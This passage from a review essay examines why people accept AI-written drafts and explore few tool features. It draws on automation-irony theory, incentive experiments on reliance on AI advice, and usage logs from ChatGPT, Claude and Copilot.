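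When a result is poor, a user has to work out why to know what to try next. Her instruction may have been vague, the model may be bad at this kind of task, or she may have been unlucky, since the same request can produce a different text each time. If she wrongly concludes that the model can't do the task, she will stop trying and may never find out that a clearer instruction would have worked.

Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which people without expertise tried to improve a chatbot by writing instructions for it. The participants drew broad conclusions from a few attempts and preferred instructions that would be polite to a person over ones that worked. They avoided effective instructions even after an interviewer recommended them and showed that they worked. A lack of motivation to explore can't easily explain this, because the interviewer had already done the exploring for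 them. The participants seem instead to have treated the chatbot as they would treat a person, which fits the tendency Carroll and Rosson described.

Self-monitoring may also explain why people accept drafts without much thought. People tend to think less about information that is easy to read, and AI tools write fluently. If a draft reads smoothly but leaves out the new time of the meeting, nothing in the writing prompts the office worker to reread it, as clumsy wording would.

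### The irony of automation

Accepting a draft can mean a worse text now or a missed chance to work faster later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the paper behind Lee and colleagues' worry about lost practice, describes another harm, to the person's own ability. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about factories and power plants where machines had taken over routine control and human operators stepped in when something went wrong.

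Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may no longer be skilled at running it. Yet the operator takes over only in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that "taking away the easy parts" of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She also noted a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which later generations would not have. The same could apply to people who learn to write with AI from the start.

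Watching a machine do a task does not replace practice at it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and she argued that operators monitor a system poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A writer who has approved 200 good drafts may likewise send the next one without really reading it.

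Fourie gives a version of this argument for writing. He treats judgement as a stock that fades with disuse and that practice rebuilds:

next year's judgement = (1 − δ) × this year's judgement + what the writer gains from practice

δ is the share of skill that fades each year. Practice includes putting ideas into words, revising, checking claims against sources and getting feedback, so a writer who carefully revises an AI draft still gets some practice. The equation also works over shorter periods. In a hypothetical case, someone who loses 2% of her skill every month without practice will have lost about 21% after a year, though she might not notice the change in any one month.

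The comparison with power plants has limits. An operator takes over because the machine has failed, and may have only minutes to act. A writer with an important letter to write can usually still use the AI, and she can take a day over it. The irony also depends on easy tasks providing practice for hard ones. An experienced writer may learn almost nothing from telling six colleagues about a new meeting time, so she would lose almost nothing by handing it over. Writing a delicate refusal to even a small client is better practice.

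### Why accepting the draft may be sensible

Many people who accept AI drafts of trivial texts may be right to do so. In the example of the $4 email, checking 1,000 drafts would take $500 worth of time and prevent $200 worth of losses. A writer who never checked them would send some flawed emails, and anyone looking only at those might accuse her of carelessness, but she would come out $300 ahead.

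The same applies to features she never uses. In the example of the 10-minute trial, four out of five attempts lead to nothing, so exploring is not worthwhile for someone who writes only 30 such emails before changing jobs. Subramonyam and colleagues note that expert users can help occasional ones by sharing what they have learned, so it may also be sensible for her to wait until a colleague recommends something. She might need only two of a tool's 50 features, in which case using only those two would show good judgement.

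Time saved on trivial writing can go to more important work, including more demanding writing. For some people the savings are large. Fourie describes a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English, compared with one hour for a native speaker, although her evidence is just as good. Having AI handle the language removes a burden unrelated to the quality of her research. Fourie thinks the danger lies mainly in letting AI work out what to say, and a note about a meeting requires very little of that.

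This defence depends on whether writers consider all the harms of not checking, and the rule for checking leaves out harm to readers and the writer's loss of practice. In the email example, checking costs 30 cents more than it saves, so it would be worthwhile if the practice it gave were worth more than 30 cents. It probably isn't for an experienced manager, but it could be for a trainee. The defence also assumes that people notice when a task has stopped being trivial, which is harder if they habitually accept whatever the tool produces.

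### What the theories predict

The theories predict different outcomes if a text becomes more important, AI help becomes more expensive, or people gain more experience with it. Most of the predictions below apply the theories to situations the original work did not discuss.

| Theory | If the stakes rise | If AI help costs more | As experience grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | People check more. | People use AI less, but check the drafts they do get just as carefully. | People check less if the tool has been reliable and more if it has not. |
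| The draft as a default | People revise more, but still stop too early. | More people start from their own words. | The draft has less influence if people's judgement improves. |
| Paradox of the active user | People under pressure spend even less time learning. | People go back to methods they know. | Improvement stops once people have a method that works. |
| Habit | Little changes while the usual method works. | The habit weakens if the cost interrupts every request. | The habit gets stronger. |
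| Imagination and self-monitoring | People try harder, but their instructions may not improve. | People plan each request more, but get fewer chances to learn. | Instructions improve if people can tell what worked. |
| Irony of automation | People who are out of practice struggle if they have to write unaided. | People write more themselves and keep their skills. | People pay less attention to drafts and write less well alone. |

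Experiments that change rewards or the price of AI help can test some of these predictions, but checking and exploring need different tests. A larger bonus for a single text raises L, the loss from a flaw, so it gives people a reason to check more carefully. It does not change N, the number of later tasks in which a new method would be useful, so people might sensibly check more and explore no more than before.

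To find out whether people explore too little, researchers would need to give them many similar tasks and enough time to benefit from a better method. If people then explored more, that would support the cost-benefit account. If they kept to their first method even after being shown a faster one, habit or poor self-monitoring would be a more likely explanation than low stakes.

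## Experiments that change rewards, penalties or the cost of asking AI

If low stakes make people careless with AI drafts, raising the stakes should make them more careful. Several experiments have tested similar ideas by changing what people earn for good work, what they lose for mistakes or what they pay each time they ask the AI for help. Most use decisions with a right answer, but two use writing tasks with small sums of money at stake.

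### Rewarding originality or technical quality

The more detailed writing study is *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, in which Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan of MIT ran two experiments on Prolific. In the first, 200 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, working from a few facts such as its zoom and battery life. Half the writers in each experiment had an AI assistant, GPT-5 mini, beside their text editor. They had to use it at least once but could ignore its output.

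The researchers also varied the reward. They told one group that only the most original texts would earn bonuses. They told the other that each text would be graded on technical quality, meaning organisation and grammar for stories, and accuracy and clarity for pitches. Everyone who met the technical standard could expect a bonus, worth up to $2 for a pitch.

Jo and Raghavan measured how alike the texts in each group were by comparing them in pairs, much as Li and colleagues had, but with seven embedding models (programs that turn texts into numbers). Among people who wrote pitches with AI, the originality group's texts were significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. Among people who wrote stories with AI, the originality group's texts were also more varied on most measures, but none of the differences were significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 writers.

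To measure adoption, or word-for-word use of the AI's text, the researchers used a program that divided each final text into overlapping runs of consecutive words and searched for each run in everything the AI had written for that person. A run counted as the AI's if it appeared in the AI's output but not in the prompt that led to that output. Without this condition, someone who pasted in her own paragraph for polishing would seem to have taken it from the AI. The measure is

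A = runs that came from the AI / all runs in the final text

The researchers used ten-word runs for stories but three-word runs for pitches, because a small edit to a short text affects a large share of its long runs. If someone takes a 110-word pitch from the AI and changes one word in the middle, 10 of the 101 ten-word runs no longer match, and adoption falls to 90%. With three-word runs, only 3 of 108 fail to match, and adoption is 97%. However, three-word runs can match by chance, especially when everyone is describing the same camera, so the figures for pitches may be a little high. As a check, the researchers also compared whole sentences by meaning, which picks up paraphrases, and the results agreed closely with those from matching runs.

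Median adoption for pitches was 0.67 in the originality group and 0.87 in the technical quality group. Most people kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little, and the originality reward seems to have moved some of them from keeping a lot to keeping a little. They still sent requests to the AI.

More effort on prompts did not clearly lead to more varied texts. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time composing prompts than those in the technical quality group, without a matching gain in variety. Pitch writers in the originality group spent barely any extra effort on prompts, yet their texts were considerably more varied. Jo and Raghavan think much of the variety came from people's own editing. That is plausible, but they had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and participants chose how much AI text to keep.

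People with more experience of AI adopted more of its text. In the story experiment, the heavier adopters rated their familiarity with AI for writing at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for the lighter adopters. The researchers read the prompts and found no substantial difference in sophistication between those written by experienced and inexperienced users. This fits the paradox of the active user, in which people stop improving once they have a method that works. But experienced users may also have had a goal the researchers did not measure, such as getting a decent text with little effort.

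Few people accepted a first draft as it was. Although 91% of the story writers with AI asked for at least one complete draft, many later described the first one as disappointing, and they usually revised it or asked for another. Only a small bonus was at stake, which counts against the idea that low stakes always lead to careless acceptance. However, the experiment required at least five minutes of writing, so participants could not accept a draft and finish in 30 seconds, as an office worker sending an email can.

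Jo and Raghavan varied what they rewarded but not how much was at stake. AI help raised technical scores, so the technical quality group had a good reason to keep the AI's text, and its higher adoption is not evidence that its writers cared less. Writers in the originality group also had to beat other people, while those in the technical quality group only had to meet a standard, so competition may explain some of the difference in adoption.

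### Paying for quality or paying by lottery

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying the stakes themselves. They asked 360 people in Venice, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could create something by thought alone. Of these, 212 could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.

The researchers used three kinds of pay. In the lottery, one person in every four received €15 at random, so writing well earned nothing extra. Under the piece rate, people earned €0.60 for each point of their creativity score, which was the average of four outside readers' ratings from 1 to 10. In the tournament, the best writer of every four earned €2.40 per point and the other three earned nothing.

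If people rely on AI carelessly when quality doesn't matter, the lottery group should have leaned on it most. The differences were small and inconsistent:

| | Lottery | Piece rate | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI at least once | 79% | 68% | 82% |
| Average number of requests | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Overlap between AI text and final text (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

None of these differences from the lottery was statistically significant. Nor did either performance-based scheme lead to longer texts or higher creativity scores.

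This experiment is the most direct evidence about low stakes in writing. It doesn't support the idea that low stakes increase reliance on AI, but it doesn't refute it either. With groups of 62 to 88 people, it could have missed a moderate effect. The piece-rate result is statistically compatible with anything from a fall in overlap of about 0.19, a large change from 0.46, to a slight rise. The piece rate was also a weak incentive, because improving a text by a full point earned the writer only €0.60 more. The tournament put more at stake, since a winner with a score of 7 received €16.80 and the other three writers got nothing, but overlap was almost the same as in the lottery.

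Participants who cared about their scores may also have had no reason to use less AI text, because texts that overlapped more with the AI's output tended to get higher creativity ratings. If keeping the AI's words helped people earn more, paying for quality would not lead them to keep fewer.

Creativity scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight and fell after that, while participants with access to the AI made about three requests on average. This gap may not mean that they explored too little. The fitted curve implies that going from three requests to eight would raise the score by about 0.4 points, worth roughly €0.25 under the piece rate, and many people would reasonably decline to write five more prompts and read five more replies for that. The extra requests also may not have caused the higher scores, because people who made more of them may have differed in other ways,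 such as how much they enjoyed the task.

### Raising the stakes in decisions with a right answer

Experiments on decisions can measure overreliance more exactly, because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. Their results conflict.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's verdict and then gave a final answer. The system was an older kind of classifier that sorts texts by the words they contain, and the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong about half the time. One group of 40 people received flat pay. Another 45 could earn a bonus, which shrank by 80 cents for each mistake on a high-stakes review and 10 cents for each mistake on a low-stakes one.

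Compared with the flat-pay group, people were more likely on high-stakes reviews to change a wrong answer when the AI was right, and more likely on low-stakes reviews to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Perhaps people save their attention for the tasks that matter most. But both effects were tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means no overlap. Accuracy was 48% to 49% whatever the pay, about what guessing would give. In a second experiment, which highlighted words to explain the AI's verdicts, the benefit on high-stakes reviews was no longer significant.

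Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, a different paper with the same main title, found more overreliance when the stakes were higher. Its 52 participants looked at pictures of creatures built from blocks and decided whether each had an invented bone disease, indicated by at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI system that was right about 28 of them. The low-stakes group expected a £1.50 bonus for getting at least 75% right and read that the disease was mild. The raised-stakes group expected £4.50 for getting 90% right and read that the disease was life-threatening.

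With the AI's advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes on the pictures that the AI got wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who thought for longer were more likely to stick to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, but this was not true in the raised-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the pictures were too complex for people to be sure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. Always following the AI would have given them 70% accuracy, which was too low to earn any of their bonus.

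The experiment was small, and it changed the bonus, the target and the description of the disease together, so any of them could have produced the result. The typical importance rating for the task was five out of five in both groups, so the low-stakes group may not have felt that the stakes were low.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used much larger samples and found that financial stakes reduced reliance on AI. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they had a better than even chance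 of being right.

Two experiments added stakes and let people decide whether to ask the AI. The stakes cut the average number of requests from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. Accuracy with the AI available rose from 10% to 17% in one and from 11% to 16% in the other. Another experiment displayed the AI's answers automatically, and the stakes still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. People must have been ignoring some of the advice they saw, as well as asking for less when they had the choice.

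Having money at stake made people more cautious about the AI but left most of their overreliance in place. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule beside every question, people with money at stake said "I don't know" to 41% of questions without AI and 8% with it. Under the payment rule, the average results work out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions for people with the AI, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

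### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a formula that may help to explain the conflict. The rule for checking a draft, described earlier, asks whether an inspection is worth the effort. This formula asks whether a person should accept the AI's answer at all or work out her own. She does better to accept it when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

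P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, P_H is the chance that the user would be right, λ is the effort of working out an answer, γ is the reward for being right, and β is the penalty for being wrong.

Suppose the effort is worth 2 cents and the reward and penalty are 5 cents each. The last term is 2/(5 + 5), or 0.2. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should accept the AI's answer if the AI is right at least 65% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the reward and penalty rise to 50 cents each, the last term shrinks to 0.02, and the AI has to be right at least 83% of the time.

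Higher stakes therefore give people more reason to use whichever source is more accurate, which may be the AI. If the AI is better at the task than a person is, or she believes it is, she should accept its answer however high the stakes are. A participant who had lost confidence in her reading of Johnson's pictures might defer to the AI for this reason.

Holstein and colleagues tested a different way of changing the balance, which was to pay people for answering independently. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's label and its level of confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout:

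- The standard scheme paid 6p for every correct label.
- The blanket bonus paid 3p for a correct label and another 3p if the person had chosen it independently.
- The targeted bonus also paid 3p for a correct label, but added 6p for a correct independent choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

Under the standard scheme, people accepted about 50% of the AI's labels. The blanket bonus cut this to 13% and the targeted bonus to 20%. But under the blanket bonus, participants often chose to label a picture themselves instead of pressing "accept", then entered the label the AI had suggested. Some admitted doing so to collect the extra money. Similarly, if a teacher rewarded students for not pasting AI text, some might retype it.

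Average accuracy was 64.3% under the standard scheme, 63.2% with the blanket bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary comparison between groups of 60 people to distinguish from chance. The very small p-values probably come from how the researchers weighted their data. The targeted bonus produced a more convincing improvement on photographs that people usually label better than the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. That bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer photographs.

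The experiment shows that people can rely on AI much less when they have a reason to. It doesn't show that low stakes caused the reliance, because the bonus rewarded independence without changing the total at stake.

### Making AI help cheaper

Working alone takes effort, but asking AI for help can also have a cost. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied that cost in an experiment with 124 people. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask AI for help, and then alone again.

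Each request revealed the correct position of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made mistakes. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (1.5 or 2.7 cents).

People who could get cheap help asked for it 6.67 times on average, while people charged about a penny more asked 3.33 times. The difference is big, but the evidence for it is weak because the researchers used a one-sided test with a 10% threshold, which is much easier to pass than the usual two-sided test at 5%. Use also varied a lot between people, and about 40% of those who could ask for help never did.

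The final stage was an unaided test. Everyone had improved, but people who had been able to get cheap help had improved least:

| Help in the middle stage | Improvement, in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group was slower. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had paid more for it. The difference between cheap help and no help again passed only the weaker test. Everyone was still getting better, so any harm here was a smaller gain in a new skill rather than the loss of an old one.

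Wu and colleagues measured the share of time each person spent on a puzzle before asking for a hint. People who worked alone for longer tended to improve more, but the number of requests had no clear relationship with improvement after the researchers accounted for initial ability. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher final accuracy and about 2.5% faster answers. This is only a correlation. People who persisted may have been more interested in the puzzles and might have improved more anyway.

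People's results while they had help were also a misleading guide to what they could do alone. When the researchers used performance in the middle stage to predict performance in the final stage, they overestimated people who had used hints and underestimated people who had not. An employer who judges a trainee by her AI-assisted reports could likewise misjudge what she can do without AI.

For writers, an AI request is usually free and takes a few seconds. If charging two or three cents really can halve the number of requests, then people ask for a lot of help that is worth very little to them because it is free. But a writer might readily pay several cents for an AI-written email, because it can replace the whole task, while a puzzle hint replaces only one small step.

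### Whether people can tell good output from bad

The results may conflict because higher stakes help only when people can tell whether the AI is right. In the checking rule, a larger loss makes no difference if the chance of catching a flaw is zero. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger bonuses reduced overreliance. This fits the explanation well because anyone can test a route through a maze by tracing it.

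| Experiment | How people could judge the AI's answer | What happened when the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | By tracing the route | Overreliance fell |
| Haduong and Smith, fake reviews | Hardly at all, since their own accuracy was at chance | Tiny changes in reliance and none in accuracy |
| Johnson, block creatures | By looking for listed symptoms, with difficulty | People took longer and relied too much more often |
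| Marcoccia and colleagues, film details | From memory, if they had seen the film | People asked less and got more right |

The film questions fit less well, because many participants had no means of judging the AI's answer, yet the stakes still made them more careful. Unlike participants in the other experiments, they could say "I don't know" without penalty. In Johnson's experiment, everyone had to choose between healthy and diseased, even if they trusted neither the AI nor themselves. People may need a safe alternative before their doubts about the AI can change what they do.

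People's beliefs about the AI probably mattered too. Several of Haduong and Smith's participants said they found AI trustworthy, although it was wrong about half of the reviews they saw. The researchers never told participants which of their answers were correct. Raising the stakes gives someone who trusts the AI a stronger reason to follow its advice.

People's ability to judge the output therefore explains only part of the pattern. The experiments also differed in the size of the payments, the accuracy of the AI and the kind of participants. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary both the stakes and the ease of checking in the same experiment, for example by giving half the participants an answer key.

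### What carries over to writing

Writers can check some parts of a draft easily. The office worker knows that the meeting has moved to Friday, so she can spot a wrong date just by looking for it. This resembles the maze, and higher stakes should make her more careful. She will find it much harder to tell whether a letter will offend a client in another country, or whether a technical claim outside her field is true. In those cases she may be more like Johnson's participants, who spent longer on their decisions but still deferred to the AI.

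Blandness is also hard to detect, but for a different reason: people can't tell from a single draft that it resembles a hundred others. Even so, the originality group in Jo and Raghavan's experiments cut back on AI text. They may have assumed from the start that AI writing is generic, in which case they didn't need to notice the problem in their own draft. A correct belief about a tool's weaknesses can partly replace checking its output.

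People may keep AI text when it helps them produce what is rewarded, which would explain the writing results. AI text helped with technical quality, and writers kept most of it. It also seems to have helped with creativity ratings in Venice, where paying for those ratings didn't reduce its use. It was less useful for standing out from other people, and writers who needed to stand out kept less of it. Higher stakes could therefore increase or reduce writers' use of AI text, as readers' ratings of Li and colleagues' essays also suggested.

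Writers can also discard the AI's draft and write the text themselves. This is a safe option, like answering "I don't know" to the film questions, though it takes more effort. The block creatures experiment had no such option. Someone who writes confidently in her first language may discard the draft as soon as a text becomes important. Someone writing in a second language may feel that writing unaided is riskier, so higher stakes could make her depend more on the AI's wording.

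The experiments offer little evidence about whether higher stakes lead people to explore. Story writers who needed to be original spent longer on their prompts, but in the Venice experiment, paying participants for quality did not increase the number of requests they made. Each participant also wrote only one text, so they had no later task in which to benefit from a new technique.

The range of stakes was also narrow. Even the winner of a Venice tournament could earn at most €24 for a text. None of these experiments had stakes comparable to those of a job application, which can affect someone's income for years.

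## Usage records: which features and ways of working people try

The companies that run AI tools have logs of people's ordinary work over months or years, including which features they open, what they type and how often they ask for changes. Experiments in which people write a single text provide little evidence about exploration, but logs can show how few features and ways of working people try. It is much harder to tell from logs whether trying more would have been worth the effort.

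### How much AI use is writing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a program to sort a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT. Writing made up 28.1% of the messages. Its share fell from 36% to 24% over the final year, according to United Nations University, while searches for information grew. At work, writing was still the most common use, at about 40% of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still listed writing among the leading uses.

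About two-thirds of the writing messages were requests for ChatGPT to change a text the user supplied, and the rest were requests for new text. The two-thirds includes summaries and translations, and requests to edit or criticise a text made up only about 38% of writing messages. The supplied text may also be a colleague's email or something an AI wrote earlier. Harvard's D3 Institute therefore overstates the finding when it concludes that the average professional uses ChatGPT less as a ghostwriter than as a "sophisticated editor-in-chief".

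Counting messages can also make drafting look rarer than it is. Suppose a writer has ChatGPT draft two letters, using one message for each, and then uses four messages to polish an email she wrote herself. Two-thirds of her messages ask for changes to her own text, even though ChatGPT drafted two of the three texts.

These figures also do not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that people gave up far more pay for help generating content than for help editing, since people may often ask for free help that they would not pay much for.

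*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted both people and messages, using 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, all sent six months after the organisation adopted the business version of ChatGPT. More than half of the people active in a given week used it for documentation or technical writing, and large shares used it for research, planning, legal work or data analysis. Messages to ChatGPT were more concentrated, and much of the total was for documents, technical work and drafting messages.

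A usage record concentrated on a few tasks could come from someone who tried many and went back to those where the tool helps, or from someone who tried a few things early on, settled into a routine and never looked again. Trying a variety of tasks also doesn't necessarily mean trying a variety of methods, since a person can ask for an email, a contract summary and a project plan with the same kind of one-line instruction.

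Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in their firm. They probably have the most to lose from missed writing practice, although they may have used some of those messages to ask ChatGPT for explanations rather than writing.

### What people do after the first answer

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in January 2026 for signs of skilled use. A program checked each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning the AI's reasoning. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work instead of accepting the first response. Users told Claude how to work with them in only 30% of conversations, for example by asking it to push back on wrong assumptions.

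The 85.7% share of conversations with refinement is too high as a guide to everyday use, because Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges. The sample left out conversations in which, for example, an office worker asks for an email, copies it and leaves, the kind of use the claim about low stakes describes. If, hypothetically, half of all conversations ended after one request and the other half resembled Anthropic's sample, about 43% of all conversations would include refinement.

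The 30% is harder to interpret. Users don't need to discuss how they want to work with an AI when they only want a short message announcing a new meeting time, and users who have already saved their preferences have no reason to type them again.

About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations users gave more directions but did less visible checking:

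| What users did | Difference from other conversations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished when it looks finished. A fluent draft may discourage a second reading in the same way. Anthropic also offers more innocent explanations for the drop in checking. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and users may run the program or show the draft to a colleague outside the conversation. Because the comparison mixes documents with software, the drop could be larger or smaller for writing alone.

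Anthropic advises people to treat a first response as a starting point. Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Some of this association is almost automatic, because questioning an answer usually takes another message, and a longer conversation gives every behaviour more chances to appear.

*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore and colleagues, 2025) examines about 250,000 writing conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and 68,000 from a public collection called WildChat. The researchers selected the Copilot conversations from about 21 million, and from both sources they kept only English conversations in which the user had sent at least two messages. Users sent an average of two more messages after their opening request. The researchers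 used a language model to sort these follow-ups into 11 types, then looked for types that tended to occur together. A small number of patterns explained most of the variation. The follow-ups included requests for further versions and questions to the AI.

This is good evidence that many writers do not simply accept the first answer, although, like Anthropic's sample, it omits people who stopped after one. It is weaker evidence about whether writers explore the tool. A writer who asks for three more versions of a retirement toast is exploring what the toast could say rather than what the tool can do, and she may work the same way on the next one.

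To see whether people try new methods, researchers have to follow the same users across tasks and separate how they ask from what they ask for. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) made that separation by dividing 211,000 real requests into the content of the request, any role the user gave the AI, the background supplied and the remaining wording, which does not depend on the task. If a user's remaining wording stays the same for a year while the content changes, that user has probably settled into a habit.

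### The prompts behind 77 student essays

Company logs seldom include the finished text. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, recorded the prompts, keystrokes and pasted text of 77 college students. The students answered a sample US university entrance exam question about machines replacing people, and could choose to use ChatGPT in a separate tab. The researchers asked them to write as if for a grade, but the only reward was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card.

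Six students never used ChatGPT, and another 33 sent it only one or two messages. Twenty asked for a complete essay, usually by pasting in the question and adding little of their own. Fifteen submitted essays written entirely by ChatGPT.

The researchers sorted 320 of the requests by the part of the writing that the student handed over:

| What the student asked for | Requests | Students who asked at least once |
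|---|---|---|
| A whole essay or a large part of one | 137 | 42 |
| Corrections, feedback or rewriting | 82 | 34 |
| Ideas, facts or a structure | 79 | 35 |
| Wording for an idea the student supplied | 22 | 10 |

Most students mainly made one kind of request, and the researchers put only 16 of the 77 in a group that mixed several. This is weak evidence that students avoid exploring, because someone who sends two messages has little room for variety and, with half an hour to write a single essay, little reason to look for a better method.

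The fully AI-written essays fit the idea that people accept drafts readily when little is at stake. However, there was no comparison group with more at stake, so some of these students might have done the same for a real grade.

The prompts alone would have given a misleading picture of how engaged some students were. One sent 11 messages, objecting to the essay's perspective and telling ChatGPT that its conclusion was "a bit too whimsical", but ChatGPT still wrote 87.1% of the final text. Another student, who did far more of the writing, asked for a complete essay but copied none of it and began typing a different one almost at once.

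Students who found ChatGPT easier to use made fewer requests for whole essays or large parts of them. Jelson and colleagues suggest that these students may have known other ways to use it. If so, learning about the tool might reduce delegation. But in Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, people with more experience of AI kept more of its text. Both findings are correlations, and finding a tool easy to use is different from having long experience with it.

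A university course allows much more exploration than a single essay. In an Iowa State University study, Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz followed 38 undergraduates from 22 majors through a course on writing with AI, which ran in autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. The Jerusalem Post reports that they analysed what the students wrote about their exercises and their own projects. According to Dunya News' *Students expected AI to make writing easy*, getting useful output took planning, precision and a clear sense of what the writer wanted to say.

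That finding supports Subramonyam and colleagues' argument that writing a good prompt requires some of the thinking a writer hoped to avoid. If they are right, someone who tries a few one-line requests may never learn what the tool can do. But the students had teachers to guide them and a semester of assignments to practice on. An office worker would have to find the time herself, and an email about a meeting needs no planning. We also can't tell from the students' reflections how much the planning improved their texts.

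### Heavy users and untried features

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that most people use only a fraction of what its models can do. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), it compared subscribers on the same $20-a-month plan by how much reasoning they used, meaning the text the model generates while working out an answer. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message.

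In the same report, 19% of paying business users who were active in a given month had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some of these users may not have needed the features, a possibility the theories of exploration allow for.

Features such as custom instructions, which store guidance on how ChatGPT should respond, are more relevant to writers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) found that these features appealed mainly to heavy users, while most departments relied on core tools such as search and file uploads. OpenAI describes the advanced features as "underused" and suggests that people may not find them, may not see what they are for or may be put off by the setup. The theories of active users and of envisioning would predict all of these barriers, but OpenAI did not test for them.

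The report also describes a router, introduced with GPT-5, that decides which features a request needs. This helps people who would never have looked for a feature, but it makes later logs harder to interpret, because someone may appear in them as a user of reasoning without knowing that it exists.

More recent figures compare firms instead of individuals. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* estimates that firms at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much a year earlier. Sending more messages accounts for only 36% of that difference, and more complex use accounts for most of the rest. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026 the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. The two reports define leading firms differently, so the 3.5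 and 8.3 figures don't show a trend.

The growth since January may have little to do with writing. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex, which can carry out long tasks such as programming on its own, generated 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for business customers. Nearly three-quarters of the messages to agents concerned coding or operating other systems. One long programming job can produce more text than a year of emails, so a firm could generate far more output than others without any of its staff learning a new way to write.

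"Skills" are reusable instructions that tell the AI how to do a particular kind of task, so an office worker could use one to get every email in her own style. In a typical week, 19% of active users at leading firms used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms. Employers' efforts may account for much of this gap, because OpenAI says that leading firms run hands-on sessions and pass successful examples between teams. If so, the gap supports the idea that learning from colleagues can save people the effort of exploring for themselves.

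None of these measures tracks exploration directly, partly because heavy users often do different work from other users. In an earlier OpenAI report, described by LeadDev, workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, but 17 times as many about coding. A lawyer who has ChatGPT compare contracts all day will use far more reasoning than a receptionist who has it confirm appointments, even if both have found the best way to use it. A person can also become a heavy user by repeating one request a thousand times, while someone who tested 20 features in January and settled on two would seem by March to have explored little.

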